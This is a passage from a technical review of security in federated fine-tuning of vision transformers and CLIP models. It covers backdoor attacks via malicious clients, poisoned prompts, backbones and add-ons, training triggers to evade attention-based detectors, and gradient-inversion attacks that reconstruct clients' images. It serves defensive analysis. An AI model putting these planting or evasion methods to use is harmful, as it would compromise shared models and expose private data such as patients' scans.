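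The comparison with earlier attacks does not settle the question either, because the triggers differ in more than alignment. Without a defence, a single-patch trigger reached 21% attack success and DBA reached 67%, against 100% for the new attack. The 21% is also suspiciously low, because a model with no backdoor gave the attacker's label to 27% of scans carrying the grid trigger. Vuillod and colleagues' single red square passed 95% on a federated ViT-B/16 with a smaller share of malicious clients, so single marks do not generally fail on transformers.

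The preprint has other inconsistencies:

- The success rate without a defence ranges from 94% to 100% between tables, apparently for the same set-up.
- Under trimmed mean, a rule that discards extreme values, success is 71% in one table and 99% in another.
- The set-up lists norm clipping among the defences, but the results leave it out.
- In a figure meant to show the trigger changing the diagnosis to glioma, the model had already predicted glioma for two of the three clean scans.

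The experiment shows that two malicious clients out of ten can plant a backdoor in a small transformer trained on small images. It does not establish that the attack works because of the patch grid, or that a large pretrained model would give similar numbers. Yuan and colleagues' test with a shifted square is still the better evidence on alignment, and it suggests that aligning the trigger with the patches gives an advantage of a few percentage points.

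### Detecting triggers from attention

If a trigger works by drawing attention, it should show up in the model's attention maps. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) located the image region that contributed most to the prediction and covered it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the region's overlap with the real trigger was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.04 to 0.19 for three convolutional networks. Covering the region greatly reduced attack success on transformers.

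Doan and colleagues proposed a different test that removes random patches from an image and counts how often the prediction changes. Removing part of a patch trigger tends to break the backdoor, while a pretrained ViT usually still recognizes an ordinary image with some patches missing. They combined this test with patch shuffling, which catches blended triggers. The combined test detected 90% to 96% of images with the plain patch trigger. It wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images on two data sets but 35% on the third.

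Neither defence held up well in later tests. Yuan and colleagues found that patch removal flagged about as many clean images as BadViT images. Liu and colleagues retested both defences:

- The patch test found 10.3% of triggered images on average and flagged 9.8% of clean ones, so it was hardly better than chance. For the plain patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it found only 3%, compared with 90% in the original study. The trigger or the settings must have differed, but the gap is worrying.
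- Covering the most-attended spot reduced the plain patch trigger's success on ImageNet to 3%, but left BadViT at 98% and TrojViT at 99%. A trigger spread over several patches can survive the loss of one.

Liu and colleagues' own attack, PASTA, trains the trigger and the model together so that attention maps barely change. It still averaged 99% success over all patches, so a backdoor in a transformer can succeed without visibly changing the attention maps.

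The newest method compares attention heads with one another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, observed that heads normally attend to different parts of an image, but a conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same place. Their first score is the average similarity between the heads' attention maps, taken from the layer where it is highest:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h<h'} \cos\left(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\right)$$

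Here H is the number of heads, and a⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ is the class token's attention to the patches in head h of layer ℓ. The second score measures how much the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is, because a faint trigger spread across the whole image affects some heads more than others. The method flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on 128 presumably clean images, which need not come from the same task.

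Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, including BadCLIP on a CLIP model and BadVision on a captioning model. They then let the attacker train the backdoor to keep both scores low.

| Attack | Triggered images found | Clean images flagged | Found after evasion training | Attack success after evasion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
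| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| BadVision | 96.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 11.0% |

Training BadViT to evade detection cut its clean accuracy from 83% to 41%. Huang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the two scores are "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers. When BadVision suppressed only the second score, it escaped detection completely, still succeeded on 35% of triggered images and left ordinary performance almost unchanged. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can submit several images. The evasion training did not affect TrojViT, which changes only the classification head, so its result is weak evidence about an attacker who redesigns the trigger. The published tests do not include PASTA.

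Nobody appears to have tested DetectViT on a federated model or on the Multi-Patch Grid Attack. DetectViT might well catch the attack, because the maps from Sudheer and colleagues show attention moving to the corners and the cross, although they write that their trigger leaves attention indistinguishable from normal.

Each hospital could run the method on its own copy of the model, so it would work alongside secure aggregation. But false alarms would be a problem. If one scan in 10,000 carried a trigger, a false alarm rate of 1.6% would produce about 160 false alarms for every real detection. The rate also depends on the calibration images. For BadViT, it rose from 1.6% to 9.4% when Huang and colleagues used photographs of food instead of plants and animals, so a hospital would probably have to calibrate on its own scans. A malicious client could also run the detector on its copy of the shared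 model and adjust its trigger before the next upload.

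## Backdoors through shared prompts and the pretrained backbone

Clients that tune prompts upload even less than clients that train LoRA matrices. In a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, each learned vector in the text encoder's input has 512 entries, so a prompt of four vectors has 2,048 numbers, about a fortieth as many as a rank-2 LoRA update. The backbone stays frozen, so no client can alter it. The small upload and frozen backbone might seem to limit what a malicious client can do and make anything unusual easy for the server to spot.

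Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested attacks on shared prompts, and none supports this expectation. In the most recent, an attack with only one malicious client out of 20 succeeded on 98% of triggered images on average, although part of that success does not come from the prompt.

### Why a small prompt can be enough

To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector, f(x), with one text vector for each class. A text prompt changes only the text vectors, while a trigger changes only f(x).

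Suppose an image belongs to class y and the attacker wants the model to answer T. Let d be the text vector of T minus the text vector of y, under a prompt that honest clients trained. Let m be the margin by which the clean image prefers its true class, and v the shift that the trigger causes in the image's vector. Poisoning the prompt changes d by a small amount e. Ignoring the rescaling of vectors to a standard length, the model prefers T to y for the triggered image if

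$$v\cdot d + v\cdot e > m$$

The formula assumes that e has no effect on clean images, which the attacker wants anyway so that clean accuracy stays normal.

The attacker can increase v · d by optimizing the trigger on the public backbone, and none of this work appears in its upload. Only e passes through the server, where averaging shrinks it and a defence may remove it. In an invented example with a margin of 0.10 and a trigger that contributes 0.08, the poisoned prompt has to supply only the remaining 0.02. A trigger that contributes more than 0.10 fools the model without a poisoned prompt. Such a trigger is an adversarial patch, or adversarial noise if it covers the whole image.

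### The first attacks on shared prompts

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, June 2025) adapts an attack on centrally trained prompts to federated learning, with 25% of the clients malicious. Each malicious client adds faint noise to some of its images, gives them the target label, and optimizes the noise together with its prompt.

*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published two months later, describes a similar attack in which the malicious clients cooperate more closely. They privately average their noise triggers after every round, so they all train on the same trigger in the next round. In the experiments, every client took part in all 100 rounds and had six labelled images for each of its classes.

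Both studies used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The table gives attack success rates under plain averaging. The BadPromptFL rates are for uneven data, where each client held different classes.

| Images | SABRE-FL's attack | BadPromptFL |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 95.5% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 71.5% |
| Food | 20.6% | not tested |
| Cat and dog breeds | 16.3% | 68.2% |

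The two columns are not a controlled comparison, since BadPromptFL, for example, allows noise twice as strong. The shared trigger probably matters too, because malicious clients that each train on their own noise have slightly different aims.

In the SABRE-FL results, the attack tends to work best where the model is least accurate. Clean accuracy was 33% on types of aircraft and 94% on cat and dog breeds. This fits the formula, because a model that barely separates the classes has small margins. BadPromptFL's results show this pattern less clearly. Its attack succeeded on 92% of triggered images from Caltech101, a set of everyday objects on which the model was 95% accurate.

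Khan and colleagues report that, on food images, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20.6% with eight labelled images per class to more than 85% with 16. They suggest that the prompt memorizes the poisoned examples better with more training data.

Uneven data across clients did not weaken the attack either. Averaged over eight data sets, BadPromptFL succeeded on 83% of triggered images when all clients had the same mix of classes and on 88% when they had different classes. The success rate was already high after 10 to 20 rounds, so stopping training early would probably protect less than it did in the LoRA experiment on satellite images.

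Neither attack reduced clean accuracy much. The largest loss in the SABRE-FL experiments was three percentage points, on the flowers data set. For BadPromptFL with uneven data, the change ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.4 on six of the eight data sets. The figures for the other two are unusable because the paper lists the same accuracy for the tuned model without an attack as for the untuned model.

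Zhang and colleagues describe the poisoned prompts as statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, but their own tests of defences partly contradict this. A filter that uses both the length and the direction of updates cut the attack success rate to 5% on Caltech101, 6% on satellite images and 2% on textures, while lowering clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The filter must therefore have distinguished malicious prompts from honest ones on these datasets. But the attack still succeeded 88% of the time on flowers and 43% on images of human actions, so a federation could not rely on the filter.

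Both studies lack an important control, a measurement of how often the trigger fools a model when only honest clients train its prompt. Without it, it is impossible to say how much of the trigger's success comes from v · e and how much from v · d.

### A detector that uses image embeddings

SABRE-FL is also the name of a defence. Khan and colleagues reason that the noise must shift an image's embedding vector to work, so that shift could be used to detect it.

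Before federated training starts, the server takes a public image collection, adds optimized noise to some of the images, and passes clean and noisy images through the frozen image encoder. It then trains a small two-layer network to distinguish clean embeddings from noisy ones. During federated training, each client uploads its prompt and the embeddings of its training images. The server excludes a fixed number of clients with the most suspicious embeddings and averages the prompts of the rest.

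The detector learned only from Caltech101 but was more than 90% accurate on the five other data sets. It lowered the attack success rate from 41.7% to 1.1% on flowers and from 93.9% to 7.6% on aircraft, with almost no change in clean accuracy. FLAME, the best of the four older defences compared, lowered it to 3.8% and 16.4%. This FLAME, which is unrelated to the LoRA averaging study of the same name, groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. With 32 clients, the detector was less effective, and the attack success rate on aircraft was 24.7%.

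These results depend on malicious clients uploading the true embeddings of their poisoned images. A client could train its prompt on triggered images and send only the embeddings of clean ones, and the server would have no way to check. Khan and colleagues did not test such a client.

The defense also requires knowing how many clients are malicious. If the server excludes five clients per round and only two are malicious, it loses three honest ones. This would be harmful in a federation with uneven data, where one hospital may have the only examples of a disease. Khan and colleagues list uneven data among the factors they did not vary.

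Finally, the detector weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Anyone can run a public encoder, so a server that already has a candidate image could compute its embedding and look for a match among the uploaded embeddings. Khan and colleagues argue that embeddings from a frozen encoder reveal little because the encoder was not trained to preserve the details of individual images. That may be true of attempts to reconstruct the images.

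### Steering the image instead of the prompt

*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the trigger rather than the prompt. It maximizes v · d in the formula so that e can stay small.

The trigger is a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the bottom right corner. At the usual image size, it fills exactly four cells of the model's patch grid, about 2% of the image. The attack has two stages:

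- Before federated training, the attacker optimizes the square on its own copy of the frozen image encoder. The aim is to bring the image's final vector close to the text vector of the target class. The attacker also brings the states in earlier layers close to the average for real images of that class.
- In each round, the malicious client adjusts the square to the current shared prompt. It then trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images and uploads only the prompt.

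All clients use the same backbone, so a trigger that works on the attacker's copy also works on everyone else's. The attacker needs to change the prompt only slightly, and honest prompts already differ from one another because the clients have different classes. Zhai and colleagues plotted the clients' prompts in two dimensions. The malicious prompts from earlier attacks lay far from the honest ones, while ShadowFPT's lay among them. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so the tests against defences are better evidence.

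In those tests, 20 clients fine-tuned a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 for 20 rounds. Each client held five classes that no other client had. One client was malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Zhai and colleagues tried text prompts, visual prompts and both together on three data sets. To combine the updates, they tried plain averaging and eight robust aggregation rules or other defences.

The table gives attack success rates on Caltech101. The best earlier attack in each cell is either A3FL or PFedBA, which targets federations that give each client a personalized model.

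| Prompts | Best earlier attack, average of nine rules | ShadowFPT, average of nine rules | Best earlier attack, plain averaging | ShadowFPT, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19.81% (A3FL) | 90.36% | 64.58% (A3FL) | 92.41% |
| Visual | 37.84% (PFedBA) | 94.25% | 66.98% (PFedBA) | 94.64% |
| Text and visual | 51.39% (PFedBA) | 98.03% | 96.01% (A3FL) | 97.73% |

The large gap for text prompts, 19.81% for A3FL against 90.36% for ShadowFPT, comes mainly from the defences. A3FL worked fairly well under plain averaging but stayed below 3% under six of the nine rules, while ShadowFPT never fell below 83%. With both kinds of prompt and plain averaging, the two attacks were almost equally successful, so A3FL was already a serious threat to a federation without a defence.

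Averaged over all data sets and kinds of prompt, ShadowFPT succeeded on 96.6% to 98.3% of triggered images, depending on the rule. The best earlier attack under each rule succeeded on 13.2% to 60.9%.

Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. The malicious client needs images of the target class, and no two clients shared a class, so honest clients had no examples of that class to counteract the malicious client's training of the prompt. The attack might be weaker in a federation of hospitals that all see the same diseases.

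The effect on clean accuracy is also uncertain, because Zhai and colleagues compare ShadowFPT with other attacks and not with an unattacked model. Compared with those attacks, clean accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower for text prompts on flowers and at most 2.3 points lower elsewhere. They do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

### How much of the effect is a planted backdoor

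Zhai and colleagues took the attack apart on Caltech101 with text prompts. The table gives averages over the nine rules.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random trigger | 21.32% |
| Optimized trigger, no poisoned prompt | 49.75% |
| Full attack | 90.36% |

The middle row shows results for a model with an unpoisoned prompt, a control that the two earlier studies lack. ShadowFPT's trigger still fooled this model on about half of the images, so on those images it is an adversarial patch rather than a planted backdoor. An outsider with a copy of CLIP and some pictures of the target class could have made the same square trigger without joining the federation.

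The adversarial part may be larger than 49.75%, because the version without a poisoned prompt apparently also omits the step that adjusts the trigger to the current shared prompt. A client receives the shared prompt in every round, so it could do this and still upload an honest prompt. Zhai and colleagues do not report that combination. The remaining 41 percentage points could therefore come from the poisoned prompt, the better-fitted trigger, or both.

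The same question applies to the results under Krum, a rule that keeps only the upload most similar to the others. The optimized trigger alone reached 25.17%, and the full attack reached 84.71%. Either Krum selected the malicious client's prompt in at least some rounds, or the adjusted trigger worked with little help from it. A record of Krum's selections would show which explanation is correct.

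The choice of defence depends on how much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone. Inspecting uploads cannot stop an adversarial patch, because no upload causes it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that defences that look for unusual prompt updates are insufficient, and their evidence supports this. But if the trigger alone accounts for most of the attack's success, a better filter for uploads will not help much either. The federation would then need a model that resists altered images, or a check on the images that users submit.

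Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL, but the nine rules do not include it. It is hard to predict how well its detector would work against ShadowFPT. The attack moves embeddings far, which should make them easier to detect. However, it moves them towards the embeddings of real images from the target class, and the detector learned to recognize faint noise, not a visible square in one corner. The malicious client could also avoid the test by uploading only clean embeddings.

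### When the model arrives with a backdoor

An attacker who supplies the backbone or a ready-made prompt does not have to join the federation, and comparing honest clients' updates will not reveal the backdoor. Four studies put the backdoor in different places, but only one used federated learning.

| Study | Where the backdoor is | Federated | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Synthetic images that the server trains on | Yes | Convolutional network |
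| *Not All Prompts Are Secure* | A removable prompt token | No | Vision transformer |
| *Exposing Functional Fusion* | A downloaded add-on that generates prompts | No | Vision transformer |
| *BadBone* | The backbone | No | Three models |

In Li and colleagues' 2024 federated experiment, the server requests 10,000 synthetic images from a generative model, and an attacker tampers with the request so that some of the images carry a trigger and the wrong label. The server pretrains the shared model on these images. After each round, it merges the clients' knowledge by training the shared model to imitate their predictions on the same images.

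The new attack had a success rate of 82% to 96% on two photo datasets with only honest clients. An ordinary attack by malicious clients had a success rate below 10% in the settings that simulate a phone network, even though the attackers scaled up their updates. When Krum was used, the new attack's success rate was still at least 79%.

In a further test, more relevant to fine-tuning, the poisoned images affected only the starting model and the server used clean images afterwards. The attack success rate fell to about 10% over the 50 rounds because honest training overwrote the backdoor, as it does after malicious clients leave. But these clients trained all the weights, whereas clients that tune prompts or LoRA matrices can only counteract a backdoor in the frozen backbone indirectly. LoRA largely failed to do so in the LLaMA tests. Resetting the LoRA parameters would not help, because it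 moves the model back towards the poisoned starting point.

#### A prompt with a switch

*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) considers a cloud company that tunes a visual prompt for a customer and then runs the model. The company trains 50 ordinary prompt tokens and one extra token that switches on a backdoor. The model classifies clean images correctly with or without the extra token, but it gives triggered images the attacker's label only when the token is present and otherwise classifies them correctly.

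Training alternates between the two modes. The company first trains the ordinary tokens to give the right answer whether or not the trigger is present. It then freezes them and trains the switch token to produce the backdoor. A penalty keeps the features of clean images almost the same in both modes. Both steps also update the trigger, a faint noise pattern.

On varied image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of triggered images on average. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points. The backdoor is inactive when the switch token is absent, so a customer who tests the service then will find nothing, even with the right trigger.

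Federated learning makes this attack harder if the clients run the finished model themselves. They have the prompt and can count its tokens, so they could tell if the server later sent a version with an extra one. If the server hosts the finished model, the clients are in the same position as the cloud customer.

#### An add-on that also improves accuracy

In *Exposing Functional Fusion* (CVPR 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues hide the backdoor in VIPER, a small add-on network for a frozen ViT-B/16. An attacker could offer VIPER in a public model library as a way to raise accuracy. At three of the model's twelve blocks, VIPER takes the model's internal state as input and generates eight new prompt tokens. These tokens depend on the image. They help the model classify ordinary images correctly, but lead it to choose the attacker's class for images with the trigger.

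On 100 classes of ImageNet, the add-on raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 91.4%, and the attack success rate was 100%. Without retraining, the attack still succeeded on almost every triggered image from five other data sets. But average clean accuracy on those data sets fell from 83.1% to 81.4%, so a user with a new task might have little reason to keep the add-on.

Liu and colleagues argue that a defender cannot remove the backdoor without losing the gain in accuracy. The conference abstract of *Exposing Functional Fusion* even calls the problem "unsolvable". One finding supports a close link between the two. A core of 0.27% of the add-on's weights was enough to produce both the attack and nearly all of the gain, while the other active weights produced almost none of either.

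The rest of the evidence is weaker:

- VIPER still worked after the removal of 90% of its weights, whereas a backdoor in LoRA matrices collapsed after 60%. However, 94.5% of VIPER's weights are practically zero from the start. If the smallest weights went first, as is usual in this kind of pruning, the test removed almost nothing that the add-on uses.
- One pass of training on triggered images with random labels eliminated the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 2.5%. Training on random labels would damage most classifiers, so this result does not prove that the two functions are inseparable.

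A fairer test would retrain the add-on with clean images, or with triggered images that have correct labels. Honest clients would train it on clean images if they tuned it together. It is unknown whether that would remove the backdoor, but the backdoor would remain if they froze the add-on along with the backbone.

#### A backbone that waits for a prompt

*BadBone* (2026) plants a backdoor in the backbone, but the trigger works only after someone has tuned a visual prompt for that backbone. The attacker uses bi-level optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem simulates the user's prompt tuning, and the outer problem searches for changes to the backbone that make it vulnerable once the prompt is tuned. An earlier attack on image encoders changed only the encoder, so that triggered images already had features like those of the target class.

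According to the summary of *BadBone*, only the tasks the attacker targeted inherit the vulnerability, and only if the user adapts the model with prompts. The attacker therefore needs some idea of what users will do with the backbone, which may not be difficult for a model aimed at a narrow field such as chest X-rays.

The experiments were not federated. If the attack also works in federated learning, honest clients would activate the backdoor by tuning the shared prompt, and none of their uploads would look suspicious.

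### What checks on a downloaded backbone can show

The simplest check is to compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the supplier published. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit and that all clients have the same one, but not whether the supplier put a backdoor in it.

Good accuracy on clean images is no evidence of safety. VIPER even increased it on the task for which the attacker had trained it.

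A more specific test searches for triggers. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, looks for the smallest change to images that makes the model choose a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. This works best for small, fixed triggers. On VIPER, all classes needed changes of about the same size, and the method flagged the wrong class. On BadPromptFL, it detected no backdoor in tests on textures and satellite images, even with 500 images.

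A trigger search can also raise a false alarm. ShadowFPT's square fooled an honestly tuned model about half the time, so finding a pattern that works does not prove that anyone tampered with the backbone. Only an unusual difference between classes, or between this backbone and a comparable one, would suggest tampering.

Some backdoors are easy to detect. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) studied models that generate text about images, outside federated learning. They found that defences borrowed from image-only and text-only models easily detected several leading attacks, whose stealth earlier work had overestimated. They then designed an attack that is harder to detect because it adapts its false answers to each image. Checks are therefore useful for catching the easy cases, but a check that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly if the attacker knew about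 the check in advance.

A test run before the model is complete can miss a backdoor. *BadBone*'s backdoor is inactive before prompt tuning, and the switchable prompt is harmless while one token is missing. Clients should therefore test the model they will actually use, with the final prompt and every add-on in place, and test it again after any change. They can run these tests on their own images without sharing the images with the server.

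A federation could also tune a second backbone from an unrelated supplier and look for images on which the two models disagree. A backdoor in one backbone should not affect the other, and an adversarial patch made for one may work less well on the other. However, ordinary mistakes would also cause disagreements, and the clients would have to train two models. None of the studies above tested this approach.

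## What the server can learn from clients' updates

A client's update depends on the images the client trained on, so anyone who can read the update can try to reconstruct those images. The server is in the best position to do this because it also knows which model the client started from.

In the simplest case, a client takes one training step on one image. Its update is then the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the learning rate and with the sign reversed. The server can compute this gradient for any image, so it can search for one whose gradient matches what it received:

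$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(x, y),\; g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here g is the client's gradient, θ the trained parameters, ℓ the loss and y the label. D measures the difference between two gradients, often by the angle between them. R penalizes images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ is the penalty's weight.

The search usually starts from random noise. The server computes the gradient for the noise, compares it with g, adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a standard attack of this kind with 24,000 steps.

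The server can usually infer an image's label from the client's gradient. In the gradient for the classification head's biases, each class's entry is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if it is the true class. When the gradient comes from a single image, only the true class has a negative entry.

### Why LoRA makes the search harder

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A full update of ViT-B/16 gives the server 85.8 million numbers to reconstruct them from, but a rank-2 LoRA update gives it only 81,418. That is fewer than the number of unknowns in even a single image, so many different images can produce the same update.

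A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values, so in principle the LoRA update is still large enough. But it is a compressed view of the full gradient. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would give for a weight matrix, the server receives only

$$\nabla_A = G B^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_B = A^{\top} G$$

At rank 2, the second expression reduces the 768 rows of G to two weighted sums. In the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is also zero, and half of the LoRA numbers contain no information.

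The server also has trouble working out where each patch belongs. G is a sum of contributions from all tokens, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum, so G carries information about a patch's position only through the positional embedding added to it. In full fine-tuning, clients train these embeddings as well, and their gradient has a separate row for each position. With LoRA, the embeddings normally stay frozen, so the server does not receive those rows. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting reconstructions can have jumbled patches and still match the client's gradients almost as well as the true image does.

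### Measuring how close a reconstruction is

The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{RMSE}}$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical error per pixel. A PSNR of 20 means an error of 10% of the brightness range, and a PSNR of 26 means 5%. Filling every CIFAR-10 image with the average colour of the data set would give about 12, so a reconstruction that scores 12 or 13 is hardly closer to the original than a plain grey square.

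PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so an image with misplaced patches scores poorly even if a person could recognize its contents. Most studies therefore also use SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local structure, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and a score of 0 is a perfect match.

### Small and large images

Guo and colleagues tested vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. Their attack adjusted the weights of an image-generating network instead of adjusting pixels, and penalized misaligned patches. It worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and small celebrity portraits from CelebA, but failed on the much larger ImageNet images. Smaller backbones leaked less, perhaps because they have fewer LoRA parameters.

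They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an upper limit on the reconstruction error of pixel-by-pixel attacks grows with the square root of the number of pixels. This does not explain the failure on large images, because the limit applies to the error over the whole image. An image with 49 times as many pixels has seven times the total error even if the error per pixel is the same.

Badiya and colleagues then also let the server prescribe a model with trainable positional embeddings at the input of every block. Clients upload the gradients for these embeddings together with their LoRA matrices. The change adds 0.016% to the model's computation. They attacked a ViT-Small with LoRA of rank 128, using an existing method called GIAS, which searches with the help of a generator trained on similar images.

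| Images and local training | PSNR, ordinary model | PSNR, added embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32), one image | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32), one image | 13.90 | 24.16 |
| Cars (64 × 64), one image | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| Faces (128 × 128), one image | 11.71 | 19.54 |
| CIFAR-10, four images in one step | 12.10 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 images in two to eight steps | 10.8–11.0 | 13.1–13.6 |

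On single CIFAR-10 images, the typical error fell from 16% of the brightness range to 5%, and structural similarity (SSIM) rose from 0.34 to 0.79. On faces, the error fell from 26% to about 11%, and Badiya and colleagues report that individuals were identifiable.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The attack by Badiya and colleagues also failed on faces when used against the ordinary model, as expected from the earlier results. Their largest images have only a third as many pixels as a standard 224-by-224 input, so it is unknown whether the added embeddings would make the attack work at that size.

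### How much depends on the conditions

Some conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker. The face generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, which is made from CelebA photographs, although Badiya and colleagues state that none of its training images were among the clients'. A generator trained on faces would be of little use against a hospital's ultrasound images.

The best CIFAR-10 figures also come from an unusual initialization, with random numbers in both LoRA matrices. With the standard initialization, where B is zero, PSNR was 13.48 for the ordinary model and 23.47 with the added embeddings, which fits the observation that a zero B hides half of the gradient. A third initialization, LoRA-One, reduced PSNR to 10.32 both with and without the added embeddings. It looks like an easy protection, but Badiya and colleagues did not examine it as one.

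A lower rank gave little protection against the added embeddings, which still raised PSNR by 10.67 decibels at rank 16, about the same as at rank 128.

The amount of local training mattered much more. Even with the added embeddings, PSNR was 13.71 when a client trained on 16 images in a single step, and 11.83 with 32 images. It was about 13 when clients trained for several steps before uploading, as they do under FedAvg. The older GradViT attack reached 14.0 on the ordinary model in that setting, so the added embeddings no longer gave the server an advantage in PSNR. The new attack still scored better on LPIPS, probably because a generator produces natural-looking images even when they are wrong.

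Guo and colleagues got similar results with a convolutional network. After several local steps, PSNR was at most 15.2 even if the server knew all the client's training settings, and at most 11.6 if it treated the update as a single gradient. They recommend large batches and several local steps as protection. A typical hospital with thousands of scans would already do this, but a phone with a handful of new photographs might not.

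### Whether such a server is still honest-but-curious

Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious. It openly announces the architecture, does not change the clients' training procedure and inserts no hidden values. The model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one, scoring 97.8% against 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 85.0% against 84.4% on cars.

Guo and colleagues define a malicious server differently, as one that modifies the architecture or parameters to worsen leakage. Badiya and colleagues' server is malicious under this definition, because they say that it adds the embeddings intentionally.

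Clients cannot observe the server's intentions, so the label is of limited use to them. A server could adopt these embeddings purely for accuracy, and a curious employee could run the attack on stored updates years later. The result therefore applies to honest-but-curious servers, but only to those with this uncommon design. Clients can refuse the design, which would lower accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, based on the figures above.

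### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can avoid the search altogether. In a linear layer, the gradient for a neuron's weights is a sum in which each input is multiplied by its error signal, and the gradient for the neuron's bias is the sum of the error signals alone. If only one input contributes, dividing the first by the second gives that input exactly:

$$\frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_j}{\partial \ell / \partial b_j} = \frac{\delta\, y}{\delta} = y$$

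Suppose a neuron receives an input of 0.6 with an error signal of 0.2. The weight gradient is 0.12 and the bias gradient is 0.2, so their ratio is 0.6, which is the input. If the neuron also receives a second input of 0.2 with an error signal of 0.1, the ratio of the summed gradients is 0.14/0.3, or about 0.47, which matches neither input.

In a vision transformer the inputs are tokens, and normally nearly all of them contribute to each neuron's gradient, so the division gives a useless blend. A malicious server changes the model so that a single patch dominates each gradient. It also has to make the frozen blocks pass the patches on almost unchanged. Once it has a token, it subtracts the known positional embedding to get the patch.

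*Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen et al., 2025) applies this principle to adapters in an attack called PEFTLeak. The narrow layer of an adapter typically gives the server at most 64 neurons to use, while PEFTLeak's predecessor, which targeted full fine-tuning, could use the 3,072 neurons of a block's two-layer network. PEFTLeak therefore combines several adapters and, if necessary, several rounds.

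By a rough count, ViT-B/16 with two 64-neuron adapters in each of its twelve blocks has at most 24 × 64 = 1,536 such neurons. At one patch per neuron, the server can recover fewer than eight complete images per round. With eight neurons per adapter, it can recover slightly less than one. The server can collect more over later rounds if the client keeps training on the same images, which is why Sami and colleagues conclude that smaller adapters do not guarantee privacy.

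Badiya and colleagues reran PEFTLeak on CIFAR-10 with a single training step. The table compares it with their own attack on LoRA.

| Images in the step | PEFTLeak: PSNR | PEFTLeak: SSIM | Added embeddings: PSNR | Added embeddings: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.25 | 0.80 | 25.91 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 15.57 | 0.77 | 20.97 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 14.90 | 0.66 | 13.71 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 14.36 | 0.59 | 11.83 | 0.11 |

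PEFTLeak is worse on single images but barely deteriorates as the batch grows, because it separates the patches instead of fitting their sum. Badiya and colleagues call its advantage on larger batches marginal. This is fair for PSNR, but its SSIM is five times as high with 32 images.

*MineGrad* extends the idea to LoRA. The LoRA matrices typically have no activation function after them to block unwanted patches, so the division does not work. Instead, Sami and colleagues alter the backbone and the LoRA matrices so that one chosen token far outweighs the others in each column of a matrix's gradient. A rank-4 matrix can therefore expose four tokens, and matrices in other blocks can expose more.

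With rank 4, the average LPIPS over 100 images from each data set was 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.21 for CIFAR-100. Sami and colleagues describe the recovered images as close to the originals. Badiya and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.24 for PEFTLeak and 0.02 for their own attack on single images, although the values may not be exactly comparable between studies.

Most of the MineGrad experiments used language models, on which the attack was more successful. It recovered short texts almost perfectly, and with 64 texts in a batch it still found 42% to 52% of the tokens. The batch result probably does not carry over to images. With a batch, the server obtains only an average of the tokens at each position, and it identifies them by checking which words from a fixed vocabulary fit that average, but image patches have no such vocabulary.

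### How easily clients could notice

Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the changes to the model. These changes also make the model perform poorly at its task. When Badiya and colleagues ran PEFTLeak through complete federated training, accuracy collapsed, and the attack stopped working once training had changed the planted values.

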